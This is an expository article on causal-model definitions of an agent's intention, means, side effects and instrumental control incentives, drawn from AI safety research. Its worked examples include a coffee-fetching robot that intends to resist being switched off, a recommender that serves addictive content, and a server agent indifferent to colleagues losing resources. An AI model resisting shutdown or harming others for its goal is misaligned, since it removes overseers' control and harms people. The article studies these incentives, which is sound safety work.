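# Intended outcomes, instrumental goals and control incentives in causal models of agents

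## Causal models of an agent's choice

An agent usually acts for the sake of only a few of its action's many effects. Researchers use causal models of agents, which describe a choice and its consequences mathematically, to work out which ones. Suppose Mr Jones turns on his lawn sprinkler. The water soaks the soil, the grass turns green, and the garden path becomes slippery. Green grass is his end, the thing he wants for itself. Wet soil is a means, which he cares about only because grass needs it. The slippery path is a side effect, because even if he knows it will happen, it is not a reason he turned on the sprinkler.

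Foresight therefore does not distinguish side effects from intended outcomes, and neither does the size of the harm. The trolley problem from moral philosophy illustrates the second point. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever that diverts it onto a side track where one man stands. The man's death is a side effect of saving the five, since the lever would have worked with nobody on the side track. In a variant known as "loop", the side track rejoins the main line ahead of the five, and only the collision with the man stops the trolley, so hitting him is a means of saving them. The number of deaths is the same in both cases, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) note in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* that people typically judge pulling the lever less permissible in the loop case.

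The formal study of the question grew out of such work on moral responsibility and out of work on the incentives of AI systems. In the work on incentives, *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) introduced the instrumental control incentive, a test of whether an agent can influence its utility through a given variable. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) connected the two lines of work by defining intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other choice just as good as the one it made.

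### Causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

A causal graph consists of variables with arrows between them. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second, and the arrows never form a loop. The example of Mr Jones and his lawn comes from an introduction to causal models that Hammond, Everitt and colleagues wrote for the Causal Incentives Working Group, a group of AI safety researchers. Their graph has an arrow from rain to the sprinkler, because Mr Jones checks the weather first, and arrows from both rain and the sprinkler to the grass.

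Calculating anything from the graph also requires a structural function for each variable, which is a rule that determines its value from the values of the variables with arrows into it. Mr Jones has the sprinkler on exactly when it is not raining, and the grass becomes green exactly when it rains or the sprinkler is on. These rules are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from background ("exogenous") variables. Their values come from outside the model, and in this example, rain is the only one.

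A setting is one complete assignment of values to the background variables, and it determines everything else in the model. The grass turns green in both the dry setting, where the sprinkler runs, and the rainy setting, where the sprinkler stays off. Each setting has a probability, and the probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of the settings in which it happens.

An intervention changes one of the rules from outside. The simplest kind, a hard intervention, replaces a variable's rule with a constant, which cuts all the arrows into that variable and leaves every other rule as it was. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose framework this literature follows, writes a hard intervention as do(X = x). Softer interventions replace the rule with one that still depends on other variables.

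Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can conclude that it is not raining, because Mr Jones only runs it on dry days, but someone who switches it on by hand learns nothing about the weather. Predicting the effect of switching it on requires knowing which way the arrows in the causal graph point, as well as the correlations between rain, sprinkler and grass.

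A counterfactual goes a step further, to what would have happened in the very case one has observed, had something been different. Suppose the sprinkler is on and the grass is green. Would the grass have been green with the sprinkler off? The answer takes three steps:

1. Update the probabilities of the settings in light of the observation. The sprinkler is running, so there is no rain.
2. Intervene in the model to switch the sprinkler off.
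3. Recalculate, keeping the updated settings. Without rain or sprinkler, the grass is not green.

The background variables make this possible because they carry whatever the actual and imagined cases have in common. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) describes prediction, intervention and counterfactuals as three levels of a hierarchy, each requiring stricter assumptions than the one below. Counterfactuals require the exact deterministic rules, which are often hard to find out in practice. They are unavoidable here, though, because asking what Mr Jones was trying to achieve means asking what he would have done if things had been different.

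### Adding a decision and a utility

In the model above, a fixed rule determines Mr Jones's behaviour. A model of choice has to leave that rule open and add a measure of how well things turn out for him. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) introduced the structural causal influence model for this purpose. Besides background variables, the model has three kinds of variable. Chance variables have fixed rules, as before. Decision variables have no rule until the agent supplies one. Utility variables have numerical values, and the agent aims to maximise their expected sum. An arrow into a decision variable, called an information link, marks something the agent observes before choosing.

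Ward and colleagues write such a model as a triple, M = (G, F, P). G is the graph. F contains a structural function for every chance and utility variable, but none for the decision. P is a probability distribution over the background variables, which are mutually independent. Each of the model's other variables has its own background variable.

A policy, written π, is the rule that the agent supplies. It assigns a decision to each combination of values that the agent might observe. With the policy in place the model has no gaps left and becomes an ordinary causal model, so in any setting e every variable V has a definite value, V_π(e). The expected utility of a policy is then its utility in each setting, weighted by the probability of that setting:

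E_π[U] = Σ P(e) · U_π(e), summed over all settings e.

A policy is optimal if no other has a higher expected utility. More than one policy may be optimal. If Mr Jones cares only about green grass, whether he runs the sprinkler in the rain makes no difference, so "on when dry, off when wet" and "always on" are both optimal.

The definitions of intention and of control incentives both apply to models with a single decision. They can also cover a long series of actions if one treats the series as a single choice of policy, made at the start. Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that one can then no longer say which of the actions an incentive belongs to.

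### A software agent that requests servers

Suppose a software agent has a task to finish and can request extra servers from a pool that it shares with colleagues. The case is invented, and small enough to work through by hand. The decision D is 1 if the agent requests servers and 0 if it does not. There are four chance variables:

- R is 1 if the agent holds the extra servers.
- C is 1 if it pays a fee.
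- L is 1 if its colleagues go without servers.
- T is 1 if the agent finishes the task.

R, C and L each equal 1 if the agent makes the request and 0 otherwise. The task is easy with probability 0.6 and hard with probability 0.4, and T = 1 if the task is easy or R = 1. Utility is U = 10T − C, with no term for the colleagues, so a finished task is worth ten times the fee.

D has arrows to R, C and L. R has an arrow to T, which has an arrow to U. C has an arrow directly to U, and L has no outgoing arrows. The only background variable that matters is the difficulty of the task, and its only arrow goes to T. Because there is no arrow from difficulty to D, the agent has to choose without knowing whether the task is easy. There are two deterministic policies and two difficulty settings, which give four cases.

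| Policy | Task | R | C | L | T | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | easy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Request | hard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Do not request | easy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Do not request | hard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Requesting has an expected utility of 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 9 = 9. Not requesting has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The optimal policy is to request, even though in the easy setting, which is more likely, the agent pays a fee for servers it doesn't need.

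If an information link let the agent see how hard the task was, the agent would have four policies to choose from. The best would be to request servers only when the task is hard, which yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6 on average. The extra 0.6 is the average saving from not paying for servers when the task is easy.

Interventions need more care when a model includes an agent, because the agent may learn of them and adapt. Suppose the servers break down, so that R = 0 whatever the agent does, while the fee still depends on the request. If the breakdown comes after the agent has settled on its policy, it requests anyway, finishes only easy tasks, and gets 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. If it learns of the breakdown beforehand, it makes no request, saves the fee, and gets 6. Hammond and colleagues call the first case a post-policy intervention and the second a pre-policy intervention. Pre-policy interventions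 are the important kind for intention, because Ward and colleagues define intention by how the agent would adapt its choice to a change in its environment.

Counterfactuals work as in the lawn example, but the observation may reveal less. Suppose the agent requested servers and finished the task. A request leads to a finished task whether the task is easy or hard, so the probability that the task was easy stays at 0.6. Without the servers, the agent would have finished only an easy task, so the probability that it would have finished anyway is also 0.6. If the agent had instead made no request and failed, we would know that the task was hard and that the agent would have finished it with the servers.

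Intuitively, finishing the task is the end, holding the servers is the means, the fee is a cost, and the colleagues' shortage is a side effect. But R, C and L have the same value as one another in each of the table's four rows. A log of the agent's behaviour, however long, would never contain one without the others, so no statistical analysis of it could distinguish an agent that wants servers from one that wants its colleagues to have none. The arrows in the causal model distinguish R from L, because R leads to the task and no arrows leave L. More generally, Everitt and colleagues say that most types of incentive are impossible to infer without a causal model of the world.

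### The agent's beliefs and the real world

A model like this can represent either the world as the agent believes it to be or the world as it is. Ward and colleagues call the first reading subjective and the second objective. The subjective reading is standard for judging intention, because what people intend depends on what they believe.

An agent's own causal model can differ greatly from an objective one, as an old example from the philosophy of action shows. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who happens to be the uncle. In an objective model, running over the pedestrian causes the death Louis wants. In Louis's own model, the pedestrian and the uncle are different people, so running over the pedestrian does not help kill the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did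 not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian.

The two readings can also have the same arrows but different numbers. If the task in the server example is easy with probability p, requesting has an expected utility of 9 and not requesting has an expected utility of 10p, so requesting is better only when p is below 0.9. An agent that wrongly puts p at 0.95 will not request, because it expects 9.5 from not requesting. An observer who knows that p is 0.6 sees the agent give up three units of expected utility, and might wrongly conclude that it has little interest in finishing the task. The values of 9 for requesting and 6 for not requesting hold on both readings only if the agent's belief about the task is correct.

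Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner build the subjective reading into their definitions by starting from an agent's "epistemic state", which combines a utility function with probabilities over causal models and settings. For blame, however, they do not require the agent's own probabilities. If a doctor honestly believes a drug is harmless because he never read its warnings, and a patient dies, they would judge him by the probabilities he should have had. This introduces a third model, the one a reasonably careful agent would have held, though it bears more on blame than on what the doctor was trying to do.

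An agent's subjective model can be hard to determine, but *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) proves that it is possible in principle. If an agent's preferences between interventions satisfy certain axioms, an observer can use them to construct a causal model, a probability distribution over the background factors and a utility function that together account for those preferences. The paper also gives the conditions under which the causal model is unique. Determining the model this way requires far more preferences than a single choice reveals.

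An agent's causal model may also change over time. In *Unintended Consequences* (2026), the agent does not know the true causal model. It starts with probabilistic beliefs about the possible structural functions and revises them as it intervenes and sees some of the effects. Such an agent's intentions depend on the model it held when it chose.

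## Intending an outcome: the counterfactual definition

One way to test whether an agent intends an effect is to ask whether it would still act if its action had no influence on that effect. Mr Jones would leave the sprinkler off if it could not turn the grass green, but would still run it if it could not wet the path. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start from this test, find cases where it fails, and add clauses to deal with them. Ward and colleagues build their own definition on the result.

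### Intending to affect a variable

In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is about to have lunch with Sibella. Louis assigns a utility of 100 to Rufus's death, 0 to Sibella's, and −200 to going to jail. The example doesn't specify the chance of jail, but if it is 10%, planting the bomb has an expected utility of 100 − 20 = 80, compared with 0 for staying at home. Louis intends to kill Rufus because he would not plant a bomb that had no effect on Rufus. He does not intend to kill Sibella, since he would still plant the bomb if it had no effect on her.

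Now suppose that each death is worth 50 to Louis, so that planting the bomb is still worth 80. If Rufus is about to die of a heart attack anyway, Louis still plants the bomb, because Sibella's death is worth 50 to him and the expected loss is only 20. He also plants it if Sibella is about to die anyway. By the simple test he intends neither death, although the two deaths are his only reasons for acting.

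Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by testing sets of variables. If both deaths will happen regardless, staying at home is worth 100 and planting the bomb is worth 80, so Louis has no reason to plant it. He intends to affect whether Rufus dies if some larger set that includes Rufus's death passes the test.

Larger sets create a new problem because they can include side effects. In the original story, where Louis cares only about Rufus, the set of both deaths passes because it contains Rufus's death. The definition therefore requires the set to be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it passes. Rufus's death passes by itself, so the pair is not minimal and Sibella's death does not count as intended.

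With these clauses in place, an agent intends to affect the variables O by doing action a if there is a set O′ that includes O, such that

- some alternative action in a "reference set" is at least as good as a, once the variables in O′ have the values that a would have given them, and
- no smaller part of O′ has this property.

"At least as good" means having at least as high an expected utility, averaged over everything the agent considers possible.

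The reference set contains the alternatives used in the comparison. Including every alternative can give the wrong answer. Suppose Daniel, a philanthropist, can fund Programme 1, which supports five schools and four clinics, or Programme 2, which supports two schools and five clinics, or nothing. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and running either programme costs 1. Programme 1 is therefore worth 8, Programme 2 is worth 6, and funding nothing is worth 0, so he picks Programme 1. The table shows what the alternatives would be worth if Daniel got some of Programme 1's results even without choosing it.

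| Results Daniel gets regardless | Programme 2 | Nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Five schools | 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 | 5 |
| Four clinics | 2 + 4 − 1 = 5 | 4 |
| Five schools and four clinics | 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 | 9 |

If both alternatives are in the reference set, supporting schools passes the test alone, because Programme 2 is then worth 9, more than the 8 from Daniel's actual choice. Supporting clinics fails alone, and minimality excludes the pair. Daniel would therefore intend to support schools but not clinics, although he cares about them equally. If the reference set contains only the option of funding nothing, neither outcome passes alone but the pair does, so he intends both.

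Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest filling the reference set with the default action, which is often doing nothing, and sometimes with the action that society would consider right. In one of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative is having no job, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job that pays the same and would have pleased his parents. They accept this because the money is a given in the second comparison. Two observers who agree on everything about an agent's beliefs and desires can therefore still disagree about its intentions by using different reference sets.

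### From variables to outcomes

Intending to affect a variable is different from intending the value it ends up with. Suppose a doctor removes part of a patient's lung because it is the only hope of curing a cancer, and the patient dies. The doctor intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a second definition. An agent intends to bring about O = o if it intends to affect O, if o is a possible result of its action, and if no other possible result has a higher expected utility.

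They admit that the last requirement fits badly when results are uncertain. Someone who buys a lottery ticket might be happy with any prize over $10,000, and it is more natural to say they hope to win the jackpot than that they intend to. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, likewise objects that an outcome may be good enough without being the best.

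Ward and colleagues drop the second definition and include outcomes in the test. They build their definition in three steps. In the simplest version, an agent intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. Suppose Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to cause the payout, because he would have no reason to start the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. The loss of the car is a side effect, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

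This version also handles the doctor example. If withholding surgery would cure the patient, it would be just as good as operating, so a cure would be intentional. If withholding surgery would lead to death, that would give the doctor no reason to prefer withholding it, so the patient's death would not be intentional.

An agent may have several reasons for one action. Alice donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and she would keep her money if donating brought only one of these benefits. Donating also puts her on the charity's mailing list. Suppose that each benefit is worth 4 and the donation costs 5, so that donating is worth 12 − 5 = 7. If she would get one benefit anyway, keeping her money is worth 4, and she still donates. If she would get two anyway, keeping her money is worth 8, and she stops. As with Louis's two victims, Ward and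 colleagues therefore allow the outcome to be part of a larger set, provided that guaranteeing only part of that set would not change the agent's choice. Each benefit belongs to a minimal pair, so Alice intends all three, but joining the mailing list belongs to no minimal set, so she does not intend it.

Ward and colleagues describe all three benefits in the example as intended. This is true of each benefit separately, but the three together are never a minimal set. If utilities add up and no single benefit is worth the donation, Alice will always stop donating once any two are guaranteed. The definition is therefore best applied to one outcome at a time.

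The last step deals with chance. A spy in an enemy navy wants submarines to sail into a minefield, which may be to the east or the west, and sends them signals about its location. The spy intentionally causes them to go east when the minefield is to the east, and west when it is to the west. But suppose some signals get lost, and a submarine that gets no signal picks a direction at random. If it sails into the minefield, the spy wanted and tried to cause that outcome, but did not intentionally cause it, because it would have happened whatever the spy did.

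To separate these cases, the definition has to refer to settings as well as variables. Suppose that signals arrive 80% of the time and that the spy gets 1 unit of utility for each submarine that hits the minefield. Signalling the minefield's location succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, where the 0.1 comes from lucky guesses when the signal is lost. Signalling the safe side succeeds only through those guesses, with probability 0.1. Now suppose that, whenever the signal arrives, the submarine is guaranteed to go where the spy's actual policy would have sent it. Signalling the safe side then becomes just as good, at 0.9. Extending the guarantee to lost signals adds nothing, so minimality excludes those settings.

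### The full definition

Ward and colleagues call a guarantee that applies only in some settings a contextual intervention. For a variable Y and a set of settings w^Y, it replaces Y's structural function with a new rule. In each setting e in w^Y, the new rule gives Y the value Y_π(e), the value it would have had under the agent's actual policy π. In every other setting, the original function applies. The guaranteed value can vary between settings, as it does for the submarines, which go east in some and west in others. A contextual intervention can also depend on background variables that normally have no arrow into Y. In the server example, task difficulty has no arrow into R, but a guarantee can still provide the servers only when the task is hard.

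Let REF(π) be the reference set, which now contains policies. An agent that follows π intentionally causes the outcomes of the variables O in setting e if three conditions hold:

1. There is a set of variables Y that includes O, and a set of settings w^Y for each variable in it, such that e is among the settings chosen for every variable in O.
2. There is an alternative policy π̂ in REF(π) such that

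   E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U with Y fixed as under π in the settings W],

   where W is the collection of all the chosen sets of settings.
3. The set Y and the sets of settings are subset-minimal, so no smaller choice of variables or settings satisfies the inequality.

The left side of the inequality is the expected utility of the agent's actual policy π. The right side is the expected utility of an alternative policy π̂ when, in the chosen settings, the chosen variables turn out as they would have under π. All other consequences, including any drawbacks, are those of π̂. If the right side is at least as large as the left, the results kept from π account for its whole advantage over π̂. Subset-minimality then excludes any results that did not contribute to that advantage.

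In the earlier definition, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare the action with the best alternative in the reference set each time they test a set of variables. Ward and colleagues need only one alternative for which the conditions hold, and their proofs keep that alternative the same throughout. On this reading, Daniel intends to support both schools and clinics even if the reference set contains every alternative. The comparison with funding nothing is enough to show this, and Programme 2 no longer rules it out.

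The disadvantage is that enlarging the reference set can only add intentions. If Mr Jones's reference set includes watering the lawn and burning down his house, then by watering the lawn instead of burning down the house, he intentionally causes the house to stay standing. A sensible reference set must leave out alternatives the agent had no reason to consider.

### Which outcomes the server agent intends

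In the server example, the agent's policy of requesting servers has an expected utility of 9, and the only alternative, not requesting them, has an expected utility of 6. An outcome passes the test if guaranteeing it raises the alternative's expected utility to at least 9. R, T, L and C all equal 1 when the agent requests servers, so these are the values to guarantee.

| Guaranteed outcome | Settings | Expected utility of not requesting | At least 9? |
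|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 | No |
| Agent holds the servers (R = 1) | hard | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10 | Yes |
| Agent holds the servers (R = 1) | easy | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 | No |
| Agent finishes the task (T = 1) | hard | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10 | Yes |
| Agent finishes the task (T = 1) | easy | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 | No |
| Colleagues go without (L = 1) | both | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 | No |
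| Agent pays the fee (C = 1) | both | 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × (−1) = 5 | No |

The agent intends to hold the servers and to finish the task. If either is guaranteed in the hard setting, the agent can skip the request for servers and save the fee. The colleagues' shortage has no effect on utility, so guaranteeing it leaves the alternative's utility at 6. Guaranteeing the fee makes the alternative worse, since the agent then pays for servers it does not get.

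Considering larger sets does not make the shortage or the fee intended. Guaranteeing the two together gives only 5, which is not enough. Guaranteeing the servers and the fee together in both settings gives 10 − 1 = 9, which is just enough, but guaranteeing the servers alone is also enough, so the pair is not minimal. The definition therefore separates R from L and C, even though all three have the same value in every record of the agent's behaviour.

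The calculation also shows that the agent intentionally causes R = 1 only when the task is hard. In the easy setting it makes the same request for the same reason and gets the same servers, but would have finished the task without them. This departs from ordinary usage, in which someone who takes an umbrella on a day that turns out dry still took it on purpose. The settings in the definition are better understood as those in which the outcome gave the agent its reason to act.

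Even on that understanding, minimality can leave out settings that seem to belong. Suppose there are two kinds of hard task, one with probability 0.35 and the other with probability 0.05, and the agent needs the servers for both. Guaranteeing the servers for the common kind alone gives 6 + 3.5 = 9.5, which is enough for the agent to switch, while guaranteeing them for the rare kind alone gives 6.5, which is not. Guaranteeing them for both kinds is not minimal, so the agent does not intentionally cause R = 1 when the task is of the rare kind, although the servers matter there just as much. This happens because the fee makes the agent willing to switch before every useful effect of the servers is guaranteed. It is therefore more reliable to ask whether an agent intends an outcome in at least one setting than whether it intends the outcome in a particular one.

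### Outcomes the agent cannot influence

Ward and colleagues argue that their definition corrects two faults in the earlier notion of intending to bring about an outcome. In their example, a recommender system chooses content to maximise the time a user spends watching. The user is in the mood for either comedy or drama, and watches anything that matches the mood or is addictive. The recommender always shows addictive content. Occasionally the user falls asleep with the app running, which adds a lot of watch time whatever is on the screen.

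Suppose an ordinary session lasts one hour and a night asleep counts as eight hours of watching. The recommender intends to affect watch time, and the best possible value is eight hours. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, it therefore intends to bring about eight hours of watching, which it has no way to influence. It does not intend to bring about one hour, because that is not the best possible value, even though that hour is the reason it shows addictive content.

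Ward and colleagues' definition gives the opposite answer in both cases. One alternative policy is to always show comedy. When the user is asleep, that policy also gets eight hours, so guaranteeing them adds nothing and minimality removes those settings. When the user wants drama, comedy would get no watch time, and guaranteeing the hour in those settings makes the alternative just as good. The recommender therefore intentionally causes the user to watch in those settings. Comparing it with a policy of always showing drama gives the same result for users who want comedy.

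Because an intended outcome no longer has to be the best possible, it can also be unlikely. Someone who buys a lottery ticket to win the jackpot, and does win, has intentionally caused the win. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would say that the person hoped to win. Legal judgements of intent favour the broader use of the term. Ashton gives the example of an aircraft owner who plants a bomb on the plane to collect the insurance. The bomb has only a 1.5% chance of going off, but an explosion would be no less intentional.

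### Intended outcomes and actual causes

The sleeping user illustrates Theorem 7 in Ward and colleagues' paper: if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own causal model.

"Actual cause" here has a technical meaning, due to Halpern. A decision is an actual cause of an outcome in a given setting if

1. the decision and the outcome both happen in that setting,
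2. some other decision would have led to a different outcome, possibly with certain other variables held at the values they actually had, and
3. no smaller part of the proposed cause meets these conditions.

Holding other variables fixed lets us handle cases with backup causes. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, and Billy would have thrown his own rock if she had not. The bottle would have shattered even without her throw. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy did not throw, the bottle would have stayed whole without Suzy's throw, so her throw is an actual cause of the shattering.

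The theorem follows from minimality. Suppose the agent intentionally causes the outcome of O in setting e, and let π̂ be the alternative policy that satisfies the definition. The agent follows π, so its decision and the outcome both happen in e, as actual causation requires.

Next, we need a decision that would have led to a different outcome, and we can use the one π̂ makes in e. We start with the case in which O is the only guaranteed variable. If O had the same value in e under π̂ as under π, guaranteeing that value would change nothing. The inequality would then still hold with e removed from the chosen settings, so those settings would not have been minimal. O must therefore have a different value under π̂.

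Finally, the cause is a single decision, so its only proper subset is the empty set. Changing nothing cannot change the outcome, which completes the proof.

The middle step needs more care if several variables are guaranteed together. Ward and colleagues compare the value of O under the two policies with nothing else held fixed, but guaranteeing one variable can change another. The argument still works if we hold the other variables guaranteed in e at their values under π, which the definition of actual causation permits. If O then had the same value under π̂ as under π, guaranteeing O in e would be redundant, and minimality would fail as before.

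This matters for a corollary that they draw from the theorem, that an agent never intentionally causes an outcome that would be the same under every policy. The corollary holds when the outcome passes the test by itself, but it can fail when the outcome passes only as part of a set. Suppose the server example also has an alarm that sounds if the agent holds servers it did not request, which reduces its utility by 10. The alarm stays silent whether or not the agent makes a request. But if the agent makes no request, guaranteeing the servers in the hard setting sets off the alarm, so the expected utility is only 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Guaranteeing silence alone also gives 6. Guaranteeing both in the hard setting gives 10, so the pair is minimal, and the agent intentionally causes the silence even though the alarm would be silent under every policy.

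Theorem 7 still holds in this example. With the servers held fixed, not making a request would have set off the alarm, so the request is an actual cause of the silence. The definition thus rules out intending things that have no causal connection to one's decision, such as the user falling asleep, but it does not quite guarantee that the agent could have changed the outcome.

The converse of the theorem is false, since the server agent's request is an actual cause of its colleagues' shortage, which the agent does not intend. The theorem also applies only to the agent's own model. Louis caused his uncle's death by accidentally running him over, but the model he was acting on did not connect his action to the death.

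### Means and side effects

The definition deliberately counts the server agent as intending to hold servers, even though the agent places no value on holding them. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), a companion paper by Ashton, lists "means-end consistency" among the properties that a definition of intent should have. This property requires that an agent that directly intends a final result also directly intends any intermediate results it must first bring about.

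Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a robot tasked with fetching coffee. The robot must acquire beans, operate the espresso machine, and resist any attempt to switch it off before the coffee arrives. It could skip any one of these steps if that step were going to happen anyway, so it intends all three. Suppose the coffee is worth 10 to the robot and the effort of each step subtracts 1, so the full plan is worth 7. Skipping the beans would normally leave the robot with no coffee and a value of −2. If the beans were guaranteed, the same plan would be worth 10 − 2 = 8, which is better than 7. The same calculation applies to operating the machine and to staying switched on, even though the robot doesn't value staying on for its own sake.

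The result holds even if no plan in the reference set skips exactly one step. If the only alternative is to do nothing, guaranteeing one or two of the steps leaves the robot without coffee, but guaranteeing all three gives it coffee for no effort, which is worth 10. The three steps then form a minimal set, so the robot intends each of them. The analysis is more complicated when an agent also values the means, like a student who wants good grades both for their own sake and for the job they lead to.

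How finely the model divides up events also affects which of them count as means. In the loop version of the trolley problem, the collision with the man on the side track saves the five. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first model the collision and the man's death as separate variables, both caused by the trolley's path. The bystander who pulls the lever then intends the collision, because if it were guaranteed, the five would be saved without the lever. The bystander does not intend the death, because guaranteeing only the death would not stop the trolley. If a single variable represents both events, the bystander does intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is appropriate for someone who cannot imagine the collision without the death. The definition therefore does not determine how closely a harm must be tied to a means to count as part of it, because the modeller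 already decides that when choosing the variables.

The same difficulty arises in criminal law, which handles it by widening the notion of intent. Ashton's aircraft owner wants the insurance money and says that he did not want to kill the passengers. In Ashton's model, the payout is worth 100, a day's shopping is worth 1, and the passengers' deaths have some negative value. The owner would do better to go shopping if the payout were guaranteed, but not if only the deaths were. He therefore lacks what lawyers call direct intent to kill. In England and Wales, however, a jury may still find the intent needed for murder if death was virtually certain and the defendant knew it, which lawyers call oblique intent.

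Ashton proposes adding oblique intent to the formal definition as a separate category. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if the side effect's probability exceeds some threshold, given either the action or the agent's success in achieving an intended outcome. The second condition covers the unreliable bomb, since the passengers will almost certainly die if the owner's plan works. Utility plays no part in the test. The server agent obliquely intends its colleagues' shortage because its request is certain to cause it. Ward and colleagues' definition captures only direct intent, so an agent that does not intend a harm in their sense may still have been aware of the harm and may still be to blame for it.

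### Relying on utilities

Every version of the test requires the agent's utility function, including its value in situations that could never arise. Ashton asks whether the aircraft owner should receive the utility of an insurance payout if the plane did not explode. If he would, guaranteeing the payout makes bombing pointless. If his utility function gives him nothing for a payout without an explosion, the verdict may change. The server calculation likewise requires a value for finishing a hard task without servers, which no policy can produce. Since U depends only on T and C, we can calculate that value from U = 10T − C, but it is correct only if the formula also holds for this impossible case. Data on the agent's choices may not show how it would value such a case.

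The test also assumes that the agent chose its policy for the sake of expected utility. If an alternative is already better, the inequality holds with nothing guaranteed, so the minimal set is empty and the agent intends nothing relative to that alternative. The test can therefore miss a real intention if it uses the true probabilities instead of the agent's beliefs. For example, the agent that makes no request because it overestimates the chance of an easy task has chosen the worse policy under the true probability, so the test finds no intention. But the agent believes that making no request is worth 9.5 and requesting servers is worth 9. Requesting would be worth 10 without the fee, so the agent intends to avoid the fee.

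In *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, Compagno and Zennaro (2026) object to any reliance on utilities and decision variables. They argue that putting the agent inside the causal model reduces it to one more mechanism and hides the difference between what the system does by itself and what the agent does to it. They also object that a variable for the agent's intention would create a loop, because effects would point back to the action. This second objection does not apply to Ward and colleagues, whose graphs have no loops and no such variable.

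Their alternative uses two copies of the causal model, one for what would have happened without the agent and one for what happened after the agent acted. Someone who turns on a heater is responding to how cold the room would otherwise have been, so the action in the second copy is a function of the temperature in the first. To test whether a smoker smokes for pleasure or for the tar deposits, one changes the pleasure, then the tar, and sees which change affects the smoking. This test resembles the behavioural version of Ward and colleagues' definition, which is based on whether the policy changes rather than on a comparison of utilities.

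Compagno and Zennaro do not require the agent to be rational, so their method could discover that someone smokes in order to damage their lungs. But they do assume that the agent knows the true causal graph. For cases where it might not, they refer to work on the agent's epistemic state by Halpern and Friedenberg (2025), in *Intents in Actions*. Compagno and Zennaro's basic method also gives each action a single goal variable, so it cannot yet represent Alice's three reasons for donating to charity.

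## Instrumental control incentives

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps to bring about something else. For example, the server agent pursues servers to finish its task. Ward and colleagues treat the instrumental control incentive as the formal version of this idea. An agent has this incentive on a variable only if its decision can influence the variable and influencing the variable would make a difference to its utility.

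### Value of control

An older notion from decision analysis, value of control, asks only whether influence would help. A variable has value of control if the agent could do better by choosing that variable's structural function as well as its own policy. For a variable X and a rule g that could replace its structural function, this means that

max E_π[U when X follows g], over all π and g, is greater than max E_π[U], over all π.

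In the server example, the optimal policy is worth 9 and no outcome is worth more than 10. An agent that controlled R could get the servers without requesting them, saving the fee and earning 10. It could also get 10 by controlling T and having the task finish by itself, or by controlling C and waiving the fee. Controlling L would leave it at 9. So R, T and C have value of control, and L does not.

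The difficulty of the task also has value of control if we draw it as a chance variable with an arrow to T. An agent that could make every task easy would finish without servers and get 10. But requesting servers does not make a task any easier, so the agent cannot use its decision to control difficulty. Similarly, Everitt and colleagues note that Mr Jones would like to control the weather but can only control a sprinkler.

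Some variables have value of control because they affect what the agent can learn. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega et al., 2019) describes a system that recommends how many calories a user should eat, based on the step count from a fitness tracker. Better tracker firmware would make the step count more accurate, which would improve the recommendations. A better estimate of walking distance would not help if the tracker calculates distance from the step count alone. The paper proves that a graph admits value of control on a variable exactly when a directed path, one that follows the arrows, leads from the variable to utility. This test applies after removing the information links from observations that cannot improve the decision. The path may run through the decision itself, as it does for the firmware.

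The 2019 paper calls value of control over a variable an "intervention incentive". If the variable is downstream of the decision, the paper treats the incentive as a sign that the agent may try to control the variable as an instrumental goal. Carey and colleagues objected in 2020 that an agent can have an intervention incentive on events it cannot bring about. A chess program, for example, would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if none of its moves could cause it. They proposed a "control incentive", which depends on what the decision can affect. *Agent Incentives* renamed it the instrumental control incentive in 2021 to distinguish it from control that is merely a side effect.

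### The definition

The definition tests whether the agent has a use for the influence it already has over a variable by changing only the part of the decision's influence that runs through that variable. Giving the agent full control over the variable would only measure value of control again.

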